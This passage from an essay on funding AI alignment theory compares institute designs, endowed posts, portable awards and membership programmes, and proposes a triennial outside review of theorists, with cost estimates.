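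This third view seems to me the most plausible for now. It explains why human guidance could matter in November and why it might not matter for long. But models may learn judgement more slowly in alignment than in mathematics, because there are fewer clear successes to learn from. In that case, human guidance could matter for the length of a career rather than "a few years".

### Evidence that would separate the three views

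Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and records of a finished research project and comparing how well agents and people continue it. The models must not have already read about the project, which rules out logical induction. MIRI's secret programme of 2017 would be a good candidate if MIRI were willing to share its notes privately. Its researchers know which approaches they dropped and roughly when. If models given the early notes spotted the dead ends sooner than outside theorists did, human judgement would look less special. The test would be imperfect, because MIRI may have dropped something that could have worked.

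Resolution could make a more direct comparison by giving the same computing budget to two sets of questions, with theorists choosing the definitions for one and AI systems choosing them for the other. Experimenters would then test the predictions on new models without knowing which set each came from. If the theorists' questions led to more predictions that held up, their posts would be worth paying for. If the two sets did equally well, the money for those posts should go to computing.

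Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would show whether the theorists' lead was shrinking, and how fast. If the lead halved every year, an institute would have little reason to offer posts lasting until retirement, but a stable lead would support long appointments.

Mathematics may give an earlier sign. So far, AI systems have become famous mostly for answering questions that people posed. If mathematicians began to build on definitions that an AI system had proposed unprompted, the case for having human theorists choose what to study would be considerably weaker.

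## Which arrangements could be adapted for alignment theory?

Nobody knows how long human theorists will stay better than AI systems at choosing questions and definitions, so a donor who pays theorists now should care how easily the arrangement can change. A donor could found a new institute, funded permanently or for about ten years, or endow posts inside a university. Other options are to give named researchers awards they can use wherever they work, or to fund one-year memberships alongside a small permanent staff.

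### Earlier proposals

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a competition for project ideas. Guillaume Corlouer's entry, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, called for hundreds or thousands of researchers and engineers, with computing power to match the leading AI companies. Corlouer also hoped to slow those companies down by hiring away their best people. The entry gave no budget. At $400,000 per researcher, a staff of 1,000 would cost $400 million a year, which would require an $8 billion endowment to sustain indefinitely.

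The Future Fund does not seem to have acted on the idea before collapsing with FTX in November 2022. An institute that depended on yearly grants from the fund would have had to find another funder within months. Even an endowment from the fund might not have been safe, because FTX's bankruptcy managers later asked charities to return gifts.

Another proposal followed the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group that studied the largest risks to humanity. FHI shut in April 2024 after 19 years, and its closing statement mentioned "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's Faculty of Philosophy, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. That month Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a campus in Berkeley, published *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*. Habryka asked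 who would join or fund a successor, and expected to be able to raise the money and run it. The main doubt was whether enough great researchers would come.

One commenter advised Habryka to start by finding a few research leads who could recognise unimportant work, choose colleagues well and attract visitors, and guessed that 10 to 30 people might be suitable. Another disagreed that the institute needed a famous researcher in charge, saying that Bell Labs and the Institute for Advanced Study had both succeeded without one. Lightcone does not seem to have opened such an institute.

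Resolution, the most recent proposal, raised more than it asked for. Within a couple of months of its launch it had its grant, an office and nearly 30 staff, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It grew this quickly partly because it merged with Timaeus, which already employed alignment researchers. Of the three proposals, only Resolution started with a group of researchers who had already agreed to take part. That may have helped it succeed, but three proposals are too few to prove much, and donors had more money for AI safety in 2026 than in 2024.

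### A new institute

A perpetual institute would be an independent charity that employs its own theorists. Suppose it has eight permanent professors and 22 junior researchers on five-year contracts. The director and a panel of outsiders choose the first professors, and after that the professors nominate new ones. Trustees review the director every five years, but nobody can end a professor's appointment for lack of results.

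Once the donor has endowed the institute (with about $240 million, on the earlier estimate), no funder can stop the work. The drawbacks are a slow start and the number of senior people needed. The Institute for Advanced Study took about three years to open its first school. If only 10 to 30 people could lead such a place, eight permanent posts would take at least a quarter of them, and perhaps most. The estimate of 10 to 30 is only a rough guide, because the commenter had a broader institute in mind than one for alignment theory.

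An institute designed to close after ten years would also employ its own staff, but every contract would end by the closing date. The founding theorists might get seven-year contracts, with a review in the fifth year to decide whether they stay until the institute closes. A director could choose most of them, because a bad appointment would last at most ten years.

Carl Kaysen's programme on information and decisions at the Institute for Advanced Study worked roughly this way, with posts that lasted only as long as its grants. A planned closing date at least gives people time to prepare.

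Theorists may prepare too early. One with two years left will start looking for work, and those with the best prospects will probably leave first. The institute could discourage this by setting aside a year's pay for everyone who stays until the end. For 30 people at about $200,000 each, that would cost $6 million. In the last three years, it could also limit hiring to visitors who have a job to go back to.

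### The Leinweber gift

A donor can avoid most of the work of founding an institute by paying for posts in an existing one. In May 2025, software entrepreneur Larry Leinweber's foundation gave $90 million to five American institutions for theoretical physics. According to Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Leinweber Foundation Announces Largest Gift Ever for Theoretical Physics Research* (2025), each institution sets its own research programme and will have three to eight endowed fellows. In return, the institutions must hold joint meetings on subjects of shared interest.

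Physics World's *Leinweber Foundation ploughs $90m into US theoretical physics* gives the shares of the $90m, with a single figure for Michigan and the Institute for Advanced Study.

| Recipient | Gift ($m) | Main uses announced |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 20.0 | Up to six postdoctoral researchers and six graduate students |
| University of Chicago | 18.4 | Endowed fellowships, faculty research, visitors |
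| University of California, Berkeley | 14.4 | Four postdoctoral researchers, graduate students, visitors |
| University of Michigan and Institute for Advanced Study | 37.2 together | Fellowships at Michigan; a forum for theoretical and quantum physics at the Institute |

Two of the universities added their own money. Chicago added $4.6 million to create a $23 million endowment, according to the University of Chicago's *$18.4 million gift from Leinweber Foundation to support new institute*. Spending 5% of that each year would provide $1.15 million. MIT added $5 million and plans to choose two postdoctoral researchers a year, for three years each. If MIT put all $25 million into an endowment, it would have $1.25 million a year at the same rate, or about $104,000 for each postdoc and student before paying for visitors and administration.

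These programmes are cheap because the universities already pay the professors and own the buildings. All four universities already had centres for theoretical physics to build on, and Chicago merged its centre into the new institute. The $240 million for a perpetual alignment institute could pay for nearly ten programmes of MIT's size, with almost 60 postdocs in total.

Alignment theory has far fewer professors who could supervise those postdocs. A donor might have to endow some chairs too, and a chair that costs $300,000 a year needs a $6 million endowment. The better opportunities are probably at institutions that have already started work in the field, such as the Fields Institute. An endowment could turn its two-year fellowships into a permanent series without founding a new institute.

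Under this design, the university would employ the theorists, and its professors would usually choose them. The professors might prefer candidates who look like good ordinary mathematicians, and a fund for "the mathematics of AI safety" could slowly become a fund for machine-learning theory. The gift agreement could prevent some of this by giving outside alignment theorists a minority of seats on the selection committee.

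A more serious danger, which FHI's closure suggests, is that the host university could obstruct the institute. According to Habryka, Oxford had stopped FHI from hiring and raising money before FHI closed. An endowment held by the university gives no protection against this. A donor could require the money to move to another institution if the host fills none of the posts for two years, but few universities would like that clause.

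The Leinweber Foundation began with one centre, at the University of Michigan, which it endowed in 2017 as part of a first investment of $10 million. It waited eight years before copying the centre elsewhere. It then expanded quickly, and by June 2026 its commitments had passed $165 million across nine institutions, according to Princeton University's *Princeton joins powerhouse network for theoretical physics with major gift* (2026). The universities all praise the gifts, but as recipients they have a reason to, and it is much too early to know whether physics has benefited.

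### Awards that follow the researcher

Some funders choose a person and let them decide where to work. The European Research Council, for example, lets scientists move their grants to another host institution. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Simons Investigator programme also fund people rather than projects, as does the Moore Foundation's *Room to take risks*, a scheme for mid-career experimental physicists.

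A foundation could give an alignment theorist $250,000 a year for seven years to cover a salary, travel and some computing. Thirty such awards would cost $52.5 million. A university or nonprofit would employ each theorist, and a panel whose members changed with each round would choose the winners. The panel would read their work in the fifth year and either renew the award or let it end after the seventh, much as Hughes does.

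Such an award would have helped Garrabrant and Demski in 2024, when MIRI moved away from technical research. They could have taken the money to a university, or later to Resolution, without having to convince a new funder that agent foundations was worth supporting.

*Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* proposed asking leading alignment researchers to name a dream team of Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and other exceptional people, then offering those people very high salaries to work on the problem. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, has since taken up alignment, but he chose OpenAI and MAISI. Such people may not lack money, and the evidence on medallists suggests that a famous mathematician who changes subject will be slow at first.

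I would give at least half the awards to people within about five years of their doctorate. The European Research Council's grants seem to have encouraged risky work only among early-career researchers, and a panel that insisted on a long record would find few alignment theorists to choose from. Some younger winners would have no employer, so the foundation would have to arrange an office, health insurance and perhaps a visa. They might also work alone, which Feynman thought was the worst thing about the Institute for Advanced Study. The foundation could bring all the winners together for two months each year.

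### One-year members and a small core

According to a job notice from the Institute for Advanced Study, its School of Natural Sciences in Princeton has seven permanent professors and about fifty postdoctoral members, who may work on any problem they like. An alignment institute could copy this with four permanent theorists and 26 members a year. The four would choose the members and answer to the trustees for the programme as a whole, but nobody would review an individual member's work for the year.

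A year is long compared with what newcomers to alignment can get now. Mentored fellowships from Iliad (2026) last 11 weeks, and Iliad added three rounds before the end of 2026 because it thinks time is short. A year would have covered Garrabrant's work on the Benford test, but not all the work that led to logical induction. The institute could let a few members stay for three years, as Princeton sometimes does. A longer stay would most help members without a university job, who might otherwise spend half their year applying for the next post.

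If the four permanent theorists all favour agent foundations, most of the 26 members probably will too. To prevent that, an outside panel could choose a quarter of the members.

This design could start small. The commenter who advised Habryka to look for research leads also suggested inviting people for a week or two, then offering paid sabbaticals of one to three months, and creating a permanent group only if those went well. A donor could pay some of MAISI's semester visitors to stay for a year, and fund permanent posts once it was clear who was good at the work.

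### The five designs compared

The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has tried all five designs in one field.

| Design | Speed of starting | Protection from funders | Protection from stagnation | Dependence on scarce senior people | Loss if the field changes course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual institute | Slow: perhaps three years | Strong once the gift is paid | Weak | High: several careers | Large: permanent posts and possibly restricted money |
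| Ten-year institute | About a year, or months if it absorbs a group | Strong until the last few years | Good: every post ends | High, and all at once | Moderate: contracts run out |
| University posts | About a year where professors already work on the subject | Strong, but the host can interfere | Moderate: fellows change, professors stay | Low for fellowships, high for new chairs | Small for fellowships, large for chairs |
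| Portable awards | Months | Strong for the length of the award | Good: a new panel each round | Moderate: a few winners and judges | Small: winners can change topic |
| Members and a core | Months at an existing host, longer alone | As strong as the fund behind it | Good, if outsiders choose some members | Moderate: about four people | Small, apart from the core |

Portable awards and memberships are the best choice for a donor who expects to learn a lot in the next five years, because neither would tie much money to today's idea of what alignment theory is. They also go well together, because awards provide several years of security and a membership programme provides colleagues. But neither would leave behind a place where a line of research could continue after its founders lost interest, as a perpetual institute might.

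Awards, like an endowment, protect theorists from a funder only if the funder hands over all the money at the start. A foundation could do this by putting all seven years of funding in a separate trust.

### A review every three years

Whichever design a donor chooses, someone has to notice when a theorist has stopped making progress. Citations would be a poor guide in such a small field, and milestones would penalize people for dropping bad ideas. It might be better to have outside specialists read the work every three years and ask what the theorist has learned, including from failures.

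Three readers, each paid for a week, could review each theorist's work. One would be an alignment theorist who prefers another approach, one a mathematician or philosopher from outside the field, and one a researcher who experiments on frontier models. The theorist would send them up to three pieces of work and a short account of what had changed since the last review. In the account, the theorist would explain which ideas they had dropped and why, and what a newcomer should now avoid. The readers would question the theorist for a day and write an assessment, and the theorist could reply.

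With 30 theorists, ten would come up for review each year. If three readers each spent 40 hours on each theorist, the reviews would take 1,200 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost $240,000, or 2% of a $12 million budget. Each theorist would get 120 hours of review, slightly more than one Open Philanthropy staff member spent on MIRI's whole research programme in 2016.

In the first review, the readers could only give advice. From the second review, in year six, they could recommend ending a fixed-term post, with two more years of pay. They could not remove a permanent professor, but the institute could stop funding that professor's visitors and junior researchers.

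Three readers examining Garrabrant's work at the end of 2015 would have seen an abandoned conjecture, an ugly algorithm that passed the Benford test, and a clear question about how to combine its strength with that of Demski's method. Garrabrant had not yet found the answer, but could have explained why the question was better than the one from 2013. MIRI's secret programme of 2017 would have done worse in such a review, because Nate Soares could not say afterwards why it had failed.

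FHI's short staff contracts were a cruder filter. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, guessed that about 30% of staff received an extension, and he thought this selected people who truly loved the work. It may have, but people with about a 70% chance of leaving also have good reason to write papers that will impress their next employer.

Resolution has also noticed the difficulty with failures. One of the questions listed in its advertisement for someone to run operations is how to sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results".

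### How the reviews could go wrong

Theorists might become good at telling stories about failure. "We learned that goals are harder to define than we thought" is true of almost any failed project, and AI systems can now turn thin notes into a persuasive account. Readers should ask for dated notes and for lessons specific enough that someone could disagree with them. They could also ask whether anyone else had used one of those lessons. The day of questions would help, because theorists would find it hard to defend a written account they did not understand.

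The field is also small enough for most readers to know the people they review. They may go easy on a friend, or on someone who will review them next year. A reader from a rival approach may be too harsh. Bringing in two readers from other fields reduces both problems, but those readers may not see why a modest-looking definition matters.

Even fair readers will make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that they give an adverse verdict on 15% of theorists who are doing well and 60% of those who have stalled. The institute could act on one adverse verdict, or wait for a new set of readers to confirm it a year later.

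| Rule | Chance that a good theorist survives four reviews | Average time before a stalled theorist is identified |
|---|---|---|
| One adverse verdict is enough | 52% | 5 years |
| New readers must confirm it a year later | 91% | About 9 years |

The second rule seems better to me, because good theorists are scarce and $400,000 a year is a tolerable price for giving them more time. But it would let a stalled theorist stay for nearly a decade. The figures are also right only if the two sets of readers make independent mistakes. If the whole field has the same prejudice against an idea, the second set will repeat the first set's error.

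The reviews might turn into milestones as well. A theorist with a review coming up will want something presentable, and may put aside a confusing problem to finish an easy paper in time. A strict review in the third year would also have come too soon for the biologists funded by Hughes. If trustees quietly began using the first review to set salaries, they would bring back much of the pressure they had meant to remove.

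Finally, readers may agree that a theorist has learned a great deal but disagree about whether any of it will make AI systems safer. Open Philanthropy's advisers had that disagreement about MIRI, and a longer review would probably not have settled it. The trustees would have to decide how many theorists to support on questions whose relevance is in doubt. They could ask readers to record doubts about relevance separately from their view of the work, so that theorists were not judged to have failed because their subject was unfashionable.
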